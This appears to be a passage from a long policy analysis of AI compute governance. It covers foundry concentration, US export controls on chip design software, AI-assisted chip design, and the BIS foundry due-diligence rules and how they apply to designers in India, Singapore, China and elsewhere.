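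Orders to Samsung or Intel would reduce TSMC's power but do little harm to compute governance. Both companies buy their EUV machines from ASML and are based in countries that already take part in the controls. Inspectors would have more foundries to watch, but still only a few. A second source would defeat the argument only if it were outside the reach of the governments that impose the controls, and China is the only serious candidate.

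Wei doubts that customers can switch easily even between established foundries. He said on the July call that choosing a process is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", because the customer has to learn the technology, run test chips and prepare capacity, which takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the experience of a very well-funded newcomer seems to support him. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Tesla and SpaceX had started their own chip factory project, TeraFab, but that by October it was in talks to work with TSMC, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate the factory.

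A secret factory looks even less likely. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a plant for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today. Barnett thinks a new manufacturing method that needs no giant factory is unlikely in the near term, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

The argument would also fail if chip designs improved so much that older factories were sufficient, because there are many more of them. GlobalFoundries, UMC and China's SMIC all produce in large volumes at mature or selected advanced nodes, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

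Nvidia's products give a rough idea of how large the improvement would have to be. The V100 of 2017, made on a 12-nanometer process, and the H100 of 2022 have dies of almost the same size, but the H100 performs 7.9 times as many 16-bit operations per second. It has 3.8 times as many transistors, mostly because of advances in manufacturing. The remaining factor of about 2.1 comes from better design, a faster clock and more than twice the electrical power, so one of the best design teams in the world got at most about a doubling from design in five years. This is a single comparison, and a chip built for one narrow task could gain more. But most design improvements also work on the newest process, so a team with access to TSMC can adopt them too and stay ahead.

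A country that stays behind in chips may still be able to do dangerous things with AI. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, they make up for the V100's eightfold disadvantage in just under two years, when the same number of old chips can do what the new chips did at the start. That is acceptable to a government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival, but a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands gains only a delay, and every design improvement on older processes shortens it.

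A third possible failure is that foundries and officials have more customers than they can check, which could happen even without better chips. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, most of them unrelated to AI. If dozens of new accelerator companies become customers, someone must establish who owns each one, whom it designs for and where its chips will go.

A deceptive customer would not have to order much. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. At 42 good dies per wafer, as in the example above, 10,000 accelerators take about 240 wafers, or roughly one seven-hundredth of TSMC's monthly output at 3 nanometers. An order of that size would not stand out in the foundry's totals. The cost of the design might not deter such a buyer either, if a parent company in a restricted country had already paid for it.

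### Denying a chip and knowing who bought it

Concentration gives governments two kinds of power, and the spread of design affects them differently. Akimitsu takes the distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who wrote in 2019 about states that control the central points of global networks. Such a state can cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect) and learn what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction for compute, between visibility into AI development and the enforcement of rules.

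Governments can deny a company advanced chips through the factory that would make them, however many firms can design accelerators. If the United States and Taiwan agree that a company may not have advanced wafers, TSMC can refuse its order. But officials first have to know which company to refuse, and a restricted buyer will try to order under another name.

Tracking where AI chips go has been fairly easy because so few companies sell them. When one company supplies 86% of accelerators, its sales records cover most of the world's new AI chips. If fifty companies shared the market, officials would need fifty sets of records, some from countries with no reason to hand them over. Foundries would still know how many dies they had made, but they would know less about where the dies went, because a foundry delivers to the designer or a packaging company and may never deal with the final buyer.

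Some proposals require very precise knowledge of where chips are. Scher and colleagues want an international agreement that would ban any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A single wafer in the worked example yields enough dies for two and a half such clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled data center. This would remove the need to rely on designers' sales records, but someone would still have to decide which of a foundry's thousands of products counted as AI chips, and more designers would mean more of these decisions.

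TSMC already investigates beyond its direct customers when it has a commercial reason to. Wei said in July that the company checks the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that its chips do not end up in a warehouse. By October it had sent teams to the United States to look at power supplies and construction, as 박 reported. TSMC can use these checks to confirm that a data center exists and has electricity, but not to learn who will rent the machines inside.

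## Design software and licensed circuit blocks as points of control

Chip engineers in Bengaluru, Shanghai and Austin mostly work with the same software. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell most of it, and US export law covers the products of all three. A government that can't restrict designers could restrict their tools, and the United States has tried this against China several times since 2022. The tools are hard to replace, but designers who lose access can keep using the software they already have for a while, which isn't possible with a foundry. The United States also lifted its broadest restriction within six weeks.

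### What the software companies supply

Synopsys (2026) alone sells a product for nearly every step of the work:

| Design step | What the software does | Synopsys product |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Compares possible arrangements of processors and memory | Platform Architect |
| Verification | Simulates the written circuit description | VCS |
| Faster verification | Runs the design on special hardware before the chip exists | ZeBu |
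| Layout | Turns the description into gates, then places and wires them | Fusion Compiler |
| Timing checks | Confirms that signals arrive on time | PrimeTime |
| Final layout checks | Compares the finished layout with the foundry's rules | IC Validator |

Cadence and Siemens compete at most of these steps, and design teams often combine products from different companies. An advanced chip can have 80 billion transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so a team can't finish one without this software.

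Synopsys also licenses IP cores, and its investor material describes a business segment for them that includes memory interfaces, security circuits and small processors. For an AI accelerator, the memory interfaces matter most. Even a start-up with a new array of arithmetic units needs a circuit to exchange data with high-bandwidth memory very quickly. This circuit is partly analog, so engineers have to redraw it for each manufacturing process and test it in real silicon. Most start-ups would rather license one that already works.

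Siemens is German, but its chip design business grew out of Mentor Graphics, an American company it bought in 2017. The ESD Alliance (2026), the design software industry's trade body, reminded its members in a June training session that US export rules apply to American products wherever they are. Akimitsu's index gives design software a score of only 2,030, but it counts the three companies as independent sellers, and they are closer to a single seller for a government whose law binds all three.

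Customers usually rent the software for a few years at a time. A license key, a small encrypted file, unlocks the functions they have paid for until a certain date. Customers also depend on updates and technical support because foundries keep revising their manufacturing processes. A cutoff therefore takes effect slowly, since installed programs run until their keys expire and gradually become less useful for new processes.

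Keys also give governments some control over software that has already left the country. BIS (2024) clarified its controls on software keys in a December 2024 rule, under which a key needs the same license as the program it unlocks. An American company that sends a Chinese customer a new key for controlled software is therefore exporting again, even if the customer has had the program on its servers for years.

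### Why a layout belongs to one foundry

A foundry's process design kit contains electrical models of its transistors and rules for the minimum width and spacing of wires. It often comes with a library of ready-made logic gates. The layout tool builds with these gates, the timing tool uses the electrical models to calculate delays, and the final check applies the foundry's rules to every shape on the chip.

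This is why a team that switches foundries has to redo its layout and may also need new versions of its licensed interfaces. The software companies also have to adapt their products to each foundry. Synopsys (2026) announced in May that it had tools and certified interface circuits ready for Samsung's latest processes, but that certification doesn't apply to TSMC's processes.

The foundry hands over the process design kit under a confidentiality agreement near the start of physical design, often a year or more before tape-out. This handover is a useful early checkpoint because the foundry can ask who the customer is and who owns it before anyone has reserved factory capacity. Refusing a customer at this stage also wastes much less money on both sides than refusing at tape-out.

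A designer with an unauthorized copy of TSMC's kit could finish a layout, but only TSMC could manufacture it. The kit is therefore useful to an ordinary designer only if TSMC is willing to take the order. An Indian start-up gets both the kit and the manufacturing from the same company. A rival foundry might learn something about TSMC's process from the files, which is a good reason to keep them confidential.

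### What US law controls

The first major American control on advanced design software concerned a new kind of transistor, the gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET). A transistor is a switch in which a gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel completely, so less current leaks when the switch is off than in the older finFET, where the gate touches the channel on three sides.

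In August 2022, BIS (2022) announced a license requirement for software specially designed for developing chips with these transistors, effective October 14. It called the technology key to manufacturing at 3 nanometers and below, and mentioned military satellites among its uses. The control came out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. This coordination makes it harder for a customer to find the same software in another member country.

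This control is narrow, however, because TSMC's 3-nanometer process still uses finFETs, so a team can design a very good accelerator without any of the software that the 2022 rule covers. TSMC changed to the new transistor at 2 nanometers, and the control will matter more as accelerators move to that process.

In December 2024, BIS added other kinds of software to its export controls, including software for designing packages that contain several chips and software that helps factories print fine patterns in several passes. Factories without extreme-ultraviolet machines rely on this multi-pass printing.

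A separate rule in BIS's regulations requires suppliers to get a license for any design software under US jurisdiction if they know the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

This rule restricts chip designers only when they use Chinese factories. It covers an engineer in Bengaluru who designs an advanced chip for a factory in Shanghai, and her employer can't avoid it by moving the project to Hanoi. But it doesn't cover a Chinese engineer who designs a chip for TSMC, because the factory is in Taiwan. To stop that chip, the government has to act through TSMC.

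It also works only if suppliers know who their customers are and what they design, and Cadence's sales in China are a discouraging example. The National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for China's military, is on the US Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations. According to BIS (2025), which settled the case, Cadence sold about $45 million of design hardware, software and technology to the university under the name Central South CAD Center between 2015 and 2020. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that the customer was the university.

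The center's ties to the university were poorly hidden. Cadence's customer database listed the center at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the university had an address at 54 Deya Road, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus. When Cadence froze the account, it agreed to transfer the center's contracts to another company with links to the university. BIS did not formally warn Cadence about the center until November 2021, more than a year after the sales had ended.

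Cadence paid BIS a $95 million penalty, about twice the value of the exports, and forfeited another $45 million in a parallel criminal case. Penalties of that size probably make other companies more careful, but a software vendor still normally does not see what its customers design, whereas a foundry receives the complete layout.

If vendors ran the design software on their own servers, they could record every use and end a customer's access immediately. US law currently treats this arrangement fairly loosely. The ESD Alliance's lawyers advise that providing software as a service does not inherently involve an export, although downloading the software, or using it to create controlled technical information, may need a license. Governments that want to control design tools have good reason to regulate cloud access more tightly, since it could give them the best information about how the tools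 are used.

### The 2025 cutoff

In May 2025 the US government tried a much broader restriction. On May 23 BIS informed Cadence that it needed a license to supply ordinary design software and related technology to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users anywhere, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. Siemens received a letter the same day. Synopsys (2025) received one on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts.

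BIS can send such an "is informed" letter to a single company without publishing a rule, and the letter is as binding as any other license requirement. The letters normally name particular customers. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) pointed out that naming all of China as an unacceptable risk was new. It meant that a company designing chips for washing machines now needed the same license as one designing AI accelerators.

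As worded, the restriction applied only if a party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military user. A Chinese company's design office in Singapore might have kept its access if it bought the software itself, although cautious vendors might still have refused to sell to it.

Chinese companies had few alternatives. The three vendors held more than 70% of China's market, according to Reuters figures in Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Stewart Randall, a Shanghai consultant who sold design software, said in 2021 that every Chinese chip design company he had met in ten years used Synopsys or Cadence, according to the risk research firm Kharon. Kharon also found that GigaDevice, one of China's leading designers, warned in a June 2025 filing that losing access could hurt its design work.

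Synopsys closed its online support site to Chinese customers and stopped deliveries. Customers could keep using IP cores they had already downloaded but couldn't get new ones, TrendForce reported. Synopsys later resumed selling some hardware and IP cores, but its essential design tools remained unavailable, according to a Reuters report summarized in Stocktwits' *Synopsys Reportedly Restarts Partial Services In China Amid US Export Curbs*. The restrictions hurt teams about to start on a new process much more than teams near tape-out, which could probably finish their chips.

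The export curbs hurt the vendors sooner than they hurt their customers. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reported that Synopsys's shares fell more than 10% in two days.

BIS withdrew the requirement on July 2, 40 days after the first letters. Cadence announced that it was restoring its customers' access (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025), and Siemens had restored full access by July 3, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025). An advanced chip typically takes more than a year to design, so 40 days was too short to show what a lasting cutoff would do.

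The letters gave the risk of military use as the reason for the restriction, but The Edge Singapore reports that White House officials imposed it as part of their response to China's limits on rare earth exports. In the trade agreement that followed, the United States promised to allow shipments of design software, ethane and jet engines if China first sped up its export approvals for critical minerals.

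China could also respond by delaying approval of corporate mergers. Synopsys was trying to buy Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, for $35 billion. Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* cites Financial Times reporting that the United States and the European Union had approved the purchase, but Chinese regulators delayed their decision after the software restrictions. Synopsys completed the purchase in July, after the restrictions had ended.

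China's willingness to trade minerals for design software suggests that it valued the software. But losing the software would have hurt China more slowly than losing the minerals would have hurt the United States. A factory that runs out of rare earth magnets may have to stop within weeks, whereas a chip company without new design software mostly loses products it would have sold a year or two later. A government under pressure from its own manufacturers will find it hard to wait that long for a software cutoff to take effect.

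The episode also weakened the case for using design software as a permanent safeguard. Officials shouldn't trade access to these tools for minerals if they believe that general access creates an unacceptable military risk, and other countries have little reason to join the restrictions if those officials don't believe it does.

Policy kept changing afterwards. In September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in November it suspended the extension for a year. According to longform.social, these were the third and fourth times in about six months that policy had changed direction for Cadence.

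By December 2026 the general license requirement for China had not returned, but the controls on software for gate-all-around transistors, multi-chip packages and advanced chips made in China remained. The main measures in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, concern data centers, chip exports and foundries, and none is a new general control on design tools. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries extends to software and technology related to advanced computing chips. Ordinary design tools belong to a different legal category, so a Malaysian design center can probably keep buying them.

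### What designers could use instead

China has a growing design software industry. According to longform.social, Cadence named six Chinese competitors for the first time in its annual report for 2025, including Empyrean, Primarius and Univista. Cadence has a legal duty to warn investors about possible threats, so the list is good evidence that these rivals exist but weaker evidence that they have caught up. In February 2026, a commentary in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, linked the upcoming departure of Synopsys's China chief to the mobilization of these companies.

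Chinese design tools are strongest in analog circuits and older processes. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it and its partners had built tools for designing chips at 14 nanometers and above. Huawei has since sold chips made on more advanced processes, but that doesn't show how much of the software used to design them is Chinese.

A new layout tool improves when a foundry shares its process design kit, checks the tool's results and reports mistakes to the vendor. China's SMIC has a strong incentive to do this with Chinese vendors, while TSMC has much less because its customers already have good tools. Chinese software will therefore probably replace American software first in designs for Chinese factories, which are the designs that BIS's end-use rule is meant to stop. A company that wants its chips made at TSMC will depend on the three big vendors for longer.

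Open-source tools are available to anyone, and export controls largely exempt published software. OpenROAD, a project that began with US military research funding, turns a circuit description into a finished layout, and engineers have used it for chips on processes down to 12 nanometers. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a free process design kit for a 130-nanometer process. Students in Bengaluru or Hanoi can use such tools to design a real chip without needing a license from a software company.

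Open design tools can't easily be extended to 3-nanometer processes. TSMC keeps its kits for advanced processes confidential, and its engineers would have to help test an open tool before a customer risked an expensive tape-out on it. Open tools therefore help more people become chip designers but do little to help them produce accelerators.

Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs and the instruction set they use, which is the list of commands a processor understands. A government with influence over Arm can use these licenses as leverage. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that Arm had decided not to sell its most powerful server designs to China's Alibaba because it expected the American and British governments to refuse permission. RISC-V is an alternative instruction set that anyone may use to build a processor. In 2020 the organization that maintains it moved its registration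 to Switzerland to reassure members worried about US restrictions.

RISC-V makes it harder to use Arm as a chokepoint, but this matters less for AI accelerators than for phones or servers. Most of an accelerator's work happens in arithmetic units that its designer invented, which neither Arm nor RISC-V covers. Nvidia uses small RISC-V processors for management tasks inside its GPUs, and this has not made it less dependent on TSMC. A designer who uses a free instruction set still needs a memory interface, a layout tool and a process design kit.

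Even Arm, one of the world's best-known chip designers, relies on outside suppliers for design software and circuit blocks. When Arm introduced its own data center processor in March 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced that it was supporting the chip with design software, interface circuits and verification hardware. A new company in India can hardly expect to do without such suppliers. Kaynes Semicon, an Indian packaging company, adopted Synopsys's simulation software in February, according to DIGITIMES.

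### AI systems that design chips

AI could weaken the link between design capacity and the number of trained engineers. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys announced they would jointly develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that operates Synopsys's software. An engineer will set a goal, and AI agents will run the tools, interpret the results and revise the design until they have a verified result for the engineer to review, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*.

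AI has already improved commercial chips. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly changes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimized circuit for matrix multiplication. Google put the simpler circuit into a forthcoming TPU, its AI accelerator. The contribution was small, and people had already designed the rest of the chip.

Models did worse on harder tests. In June 2025 Nvidia researchers published 783 hardware design and verification problems written by experienced engineers. The best models at the time solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems at the first attempt. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what AI can do now.

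Verification and debugging are well suited to automation because the software can check whether a proposed fix works. Synopsys (2026) reported in July that a fully autonomous debugging system, developed with Microsoft and used by AMD, had shortened debugging cycles by up to 40% in initial tests. That figure is the best case and applies only to debugging. If debugging takes 30% of a project's schedule, a 40% reduction shortens the whole project by 12%.

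Synopsys and Nvidia are also automating the search for untested behavior in a design. Engineers spend a lot of time writing tests for the last few situations that earlier tests missed. The companies' system reads the specification, divides the work among specialized agents, runs the tests and traces failures to their causes, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration*. Siemens wants AI agents to halve chip design time, according to Chen (2026) in *Siemens EDA pushes agentic AI to cut chip design cycles in half*.

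The best figures come from companies that sell the AI systems, and they cover time saved on parts of a project. Nobody has yet shown in public that a few people with AI can design a competitive data center accelerator from start to finish. AI has improved quickly at writing software, so it would be unwise to assume that such a demonstration is far off.

These agents still use the established simulators, layout tools and foundry files, which are easier to restrict through export controls than an open AI model. Synopsys and Nvidia's system runs on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which anyone can download, so a government would struggle to restrict that part. As AI replaces more of the engineers' labor, control over the tools could therefore become more important.

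But AI could help Chinese companies write their own design software faster. Some investors already think AI could replace Synopsys's products, according to an October report by the Chinese technology site IT Home on a Nikkei Asia interview with Synopsys executive Ravi Subramanian. Subramanian said Synopsys was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to offer something like GPT-Synopsys in China. If these plans succeed, Chinese chip companies will get AI design help together with American tools, and Synopsys would lose even more business in another cutoff.

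Automation could weaken or strengthen India's position in chip design. Many of its engineers implement and verify designs specified by a head office, and AI companies are automating this work. Synopsys (2025) marketed its AI assistant partly as an answer to a shortage of engineers. That shortage is one of the main reasons American companies hire abroad, so they may need fewer people in Bengaluru. But an Indian start-up with a good architect could also use AI tools to finish a chip that would once have required hundreds of experienced engineers. In either case, India's 20% share of design engineers would become a less accurate guide to its share of the world's design capacity.

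Cheaper design could also produce many more accelerator companies. At SIA's estimate of design costs, a company that makes only 10,000 advanced chips pays about $54,000 per chip for design. If AI halved that cost, the company would still pay $27,000 per chip, close to the price of an H100. A 90% reduction would cut it to about $5,400, and small production runs would start to make sense for companies and governments that now buy from Nvidia. They would all need a foundry, which would have to identify them.

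## How foundries must check who designed a chip

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a processor die from TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, which sells Bitcoin mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei.

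Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 case for compute governance with Sastry, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million matching dies, according to an April 2025 Reuters report. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number above two million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so either estimate implies enough for at least a million accelerators if Huawei could get the memory for them. TSMC could easily overlook an order for 10,000 accelerators, but this one would have taken roughly 50,000 to 70,000 wafers at the 42 good dies per wafer assumed earlier.

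In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a new rule for foundries. Reuters later reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Sophgo never hid that it was Chinese. TSMC could legally make 7-nanometer chips for a Chinese company that was not blacklisted, as long as the chips stayed below the performance thresholds. TSMC misjudged what the dies were for and who would end up with them. Rules since then have relied increasingly on who the designer is, which is easier for a foundry to find out.

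### Why the customer's word was not enough

A foundry has trouble catching a customer who understates a chip's performance, for reasons BIS (2025) gave in the January rule. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and even if it doesn't, it is hard to work out from the file how fast the chip will be. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never learn what the die became part of.

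BIS warned foundries in 2023 that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a license. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. The first controls, in 2022, had a similar weakness because they relied partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that manufacturers could simply understate that speed.

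The January rule therefore relies on two facts that are easier to verify. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work with the packaging company to determine the number of transistors.

### Three ways to clear a chip

Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip designed for data centers if it is made at 16/14 nanometers or below or has non-planar transistors, which include finFETs and gate-all-around transistors. BIS confirmed in February 2025 that chips covered by this presumption needed a license for every destination.

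That would have stopped most of the advanced chip trade, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must show |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's performance is below the AI chip thresholds |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and Group D:5 | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
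| A packaging company (OSAT) on BIS's approved list | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted by name. The initial list had 33, most of them American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. A few were from Taiwan, Japan and Europe, such as MediaTek, Sony and Infineon, but none were headquartered in India, Israel, South Korea or Southeast Asia.

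An authorized designer comes from a country that BIS trusts but has not been through this vetting. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in Group D:5 or Macau. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the A:1 and A:5 countries as close US allies, which is slightly imprecise because A:5 includes India.

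Both kinds of designer must still give the foundry a data sheet or other statement of the chip's performance, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. The foundry therefore relies on the customer's own statement, but only from customers with a good record or a trusted home country. For authorized designers, the foundry must also send BIS a quarterly report with the customer's details, a completed vetting form, and the types and quantities of chips sold. The form covers warning signs such as a customer who seems to be overpaying, or a freight company listed as the final destination.

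The transistor count does not depend on the customer's honesty at all. BIS defines it as

transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process can make × die area in mm²,

added up over the dies in the package. A foundry knows both numbers without opening the design file. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a 300 mm² die counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. Two of those dies in one package count as 54 billion and fail, as does a single die of 600 mm². Dies for data center accelerators are often at least that large, so the January rule would very probably have stopped the Sophgo order.

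The packager also has to be trustworthy, because only the company that assembles the chip can count everything in the package. BIS approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and specialists such as Amkor and ASE. The list includes one company from Malaysia and one from Brazil, but none from India.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for approval. Less than a week before that date, BIS postponed the change to December 31 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A company that applies on the last day will be authorized until June 29, 2027, and will then need either approval or one of the other two routes.

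### What changed in November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, the second and third routes have been closed to many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that foundries and packagers can no longer clear a chip by counting its transistors if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. For these designers, only the first route, approved or authorized status, is left.

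According to ETNews, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. BIS says the five named countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories abroad.

The other half of the rule covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It narrows the position BIS has held since 2009 that providing such access is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

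BIS will have to run this system but did not design it. BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### Where India, Vietnam, Israel and the UAE stand

A designer's options now depend heavily on which Country Groups its home country belongs to. The table shows how the January definitions and the November changes apply to companies whose offices and ultimate parent are in the same country.

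| Designer's country | Relevant groups | Ways left to clear a chip |
|---|---|---|
| India | A:5 | All three |
| Israel | A:6 and D:4 | Approved designer, and probably the two transistor counts |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Approved designer |
| United Arab Emirates | D:4 | Approved designer |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Named in the rule | Approved designer |
| China | D:5 | None, so the foundry needs a license |

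India has the most favorable position of the growing design hubs. It is in Country Group A:5 and not in Group D, so its companies can be authorized designers. They can also still rely on both transistor counts.

It is less clear how the rule treats Israeli designers. Israel is not in A:1 or A:5, so an Israeli company can't be authorized. It is in D:4, which ETNews lists among the affected groups without mentioning exceptions. But BIS describes the affected designers as those in places that need a license for AI chips, and Israel has been exempt from that requirement since 2023 because it is also in A:6. On that reading, Israeli designers can still use the transistor counts. Annapurna Labs is unaffected either way because its owner, Amazon, is an approved designer.

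Vietnam has long been in D:1 and has repeatedly asked the United States to remove it. While it remains there, Vietnamese companies need approval or a license for any chip at 16 nanometers or below. Companies in the UAE face the same requirement because the country is in D:4, the missile technology group, though that listing is unrelated to its chip industry.

A company headquartered in one of the five newly named countries can't qualify under the "authorized" half of the first route, because none of the five is in A:1 or A:5. That half is useful for foreign companies with an office in one of the five, such as a Dutch designer with a subsidiary in Penang.

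Approval is open to all of these companies in principle. Officials consider an applicant's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion, and whether its home country has proper export controls and supports the international control regimes. The last criterion should help Indian applicants, since India belongs to three of the four main regimes. An applicant must already have designed chips or have credible plans to. A refusal doesn't create a new license requirement or rule out a license.

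### Four designers at the foundry

TSMC has already made chips on its 12-nanometer process for some start-ups in India's incentive program, so the presumption applies to them. An Indian-owned start-up can currently be authorized if it agrees to the quarterly reporting, but from January it will also have to apply for approval. If BIS is slow or refuses, TSMC can still overcome the presumption by packaging the chip and confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Hardly any 12-nanometer chip comes near that limit.

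If the same company designs an AI accelerator, nobody can truthfully vouch that it isn't one, so the chip is controlled and the license requirement depends on where it is going. The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement and went back to a list of destinations, which doesn't include India. TSMC could therefore apparently ship an Indian company's accelerators to India without a US license. Sending the dies to Malaysia for packaging could bring the requirement back. BIS kept an exception for chips still in production, but the January rule limited it to chips from approved or authorized designers, so the company's status still matters. Selling the finished accelerators to China would need a license in any case.

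On paper, then, US law poses few obstacles to an Indian accelerator company. The company will have a much harder time finding money and factory capacity.

An American company's team in Bengaluru can meet the foundry rule even more easily. AMD is an approved designer, so it can vouch for its own chips regardless of which of its offices did the layout. The same is true of Nvidia, Qualcomm, Intel and Texas Instruments, which together employ a large share of India's chip designers. The rule therefore addresses the spread of company ownership and has little effect on the spread of employment.

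A Singapore company with a Chinese parent has lost the most. It could never be approved or authorized, because BIS excludes any company whose ultimate parent is in Group D:5, on the grounds that such companies may come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Until November 18, a foundry or approved packager could still clear the company's chips by counting transistors. Now all its chips at 16 nanometers or below need a license, whatever their use. An otherwise identical company with a Singaporean parent can apply for approval.

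Such companies are common and often exist for ordinary commercial reasons. Shu (2026), in *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label*, describes a growing number of Chinese chip and technology companies that set up a corporate entity in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. Because the rule doesn't require anyone to work out a company's motives, it is simple to apply, but it also covers companies with nothing to hide.

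The fourth designer is a Chinese phone-chip company. Xiaomi is one example. TSMC made its 2025 phone processor, the XRING O1, on a 3-nanometer process, and Xiaomi says the chip has 19 billion transistors. Foundries used to be able to clear a chip under the transistor limit by packaging it themselves. They can no longer do this for a Chinese designer, so they have to treat a phone processor as a data center chip and apply for a license.

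It isn't clear how BIS will handle these applications, because it wrote the conditions of its January 2026 case-by-case review for finished American accelerators. One condition is that sales to China must not reduce the foundry capacity available to US customers. A Chinese phone company would struggle to show this if it ordered wafers from a foundry with no spare capacity.

### Halted phone and car chips

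Within a day, TSMC called a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers will generally have to use its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

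Another source in the same report said that before the rule, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process, and that this lasted until November 19, two years after the Sophgo discovery. Reuters could not verify how those orders were arranged. If the source is right, the transistor counts had left a gap that AI chip designers could use, and the government had a good reason to close it.

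Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, summarizes reports from the Financial Times and Nikkei Asia that both foundries told Chinese customers certain deliveries would stop while they applied for licenses. The pauses affected processors for phones and cars. TSMC also paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they were affected. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, also lists television chips and notes that the 16- and 14-nanometer processes are a decade old.

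These pauses show that the United States can change within days what a Taiwanese and a Korean factory will make. It is unclear how long the disruption will last, because BIS may license most phone and car chips once it has read the applications.

### Does the rule catch too much?

The chip industry's best objection is that some older processes can't produce a die that reaches the transistor limit, whatever its design. At 16 nanometers, TSMC fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimeter, and a lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, so the largest possible die has about 25 billion transistors.

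Nvidia's V100 shows what a first-rate team could achieve on a 12-nanometer process. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 125 × 16 = 2,000, below the threshold of 4,800. Its performance density is about 2.5, below the threshold of 5.92. So a chip made on the same kind of process and presented as a television chip is very unlikely to be a controlled accelerator.

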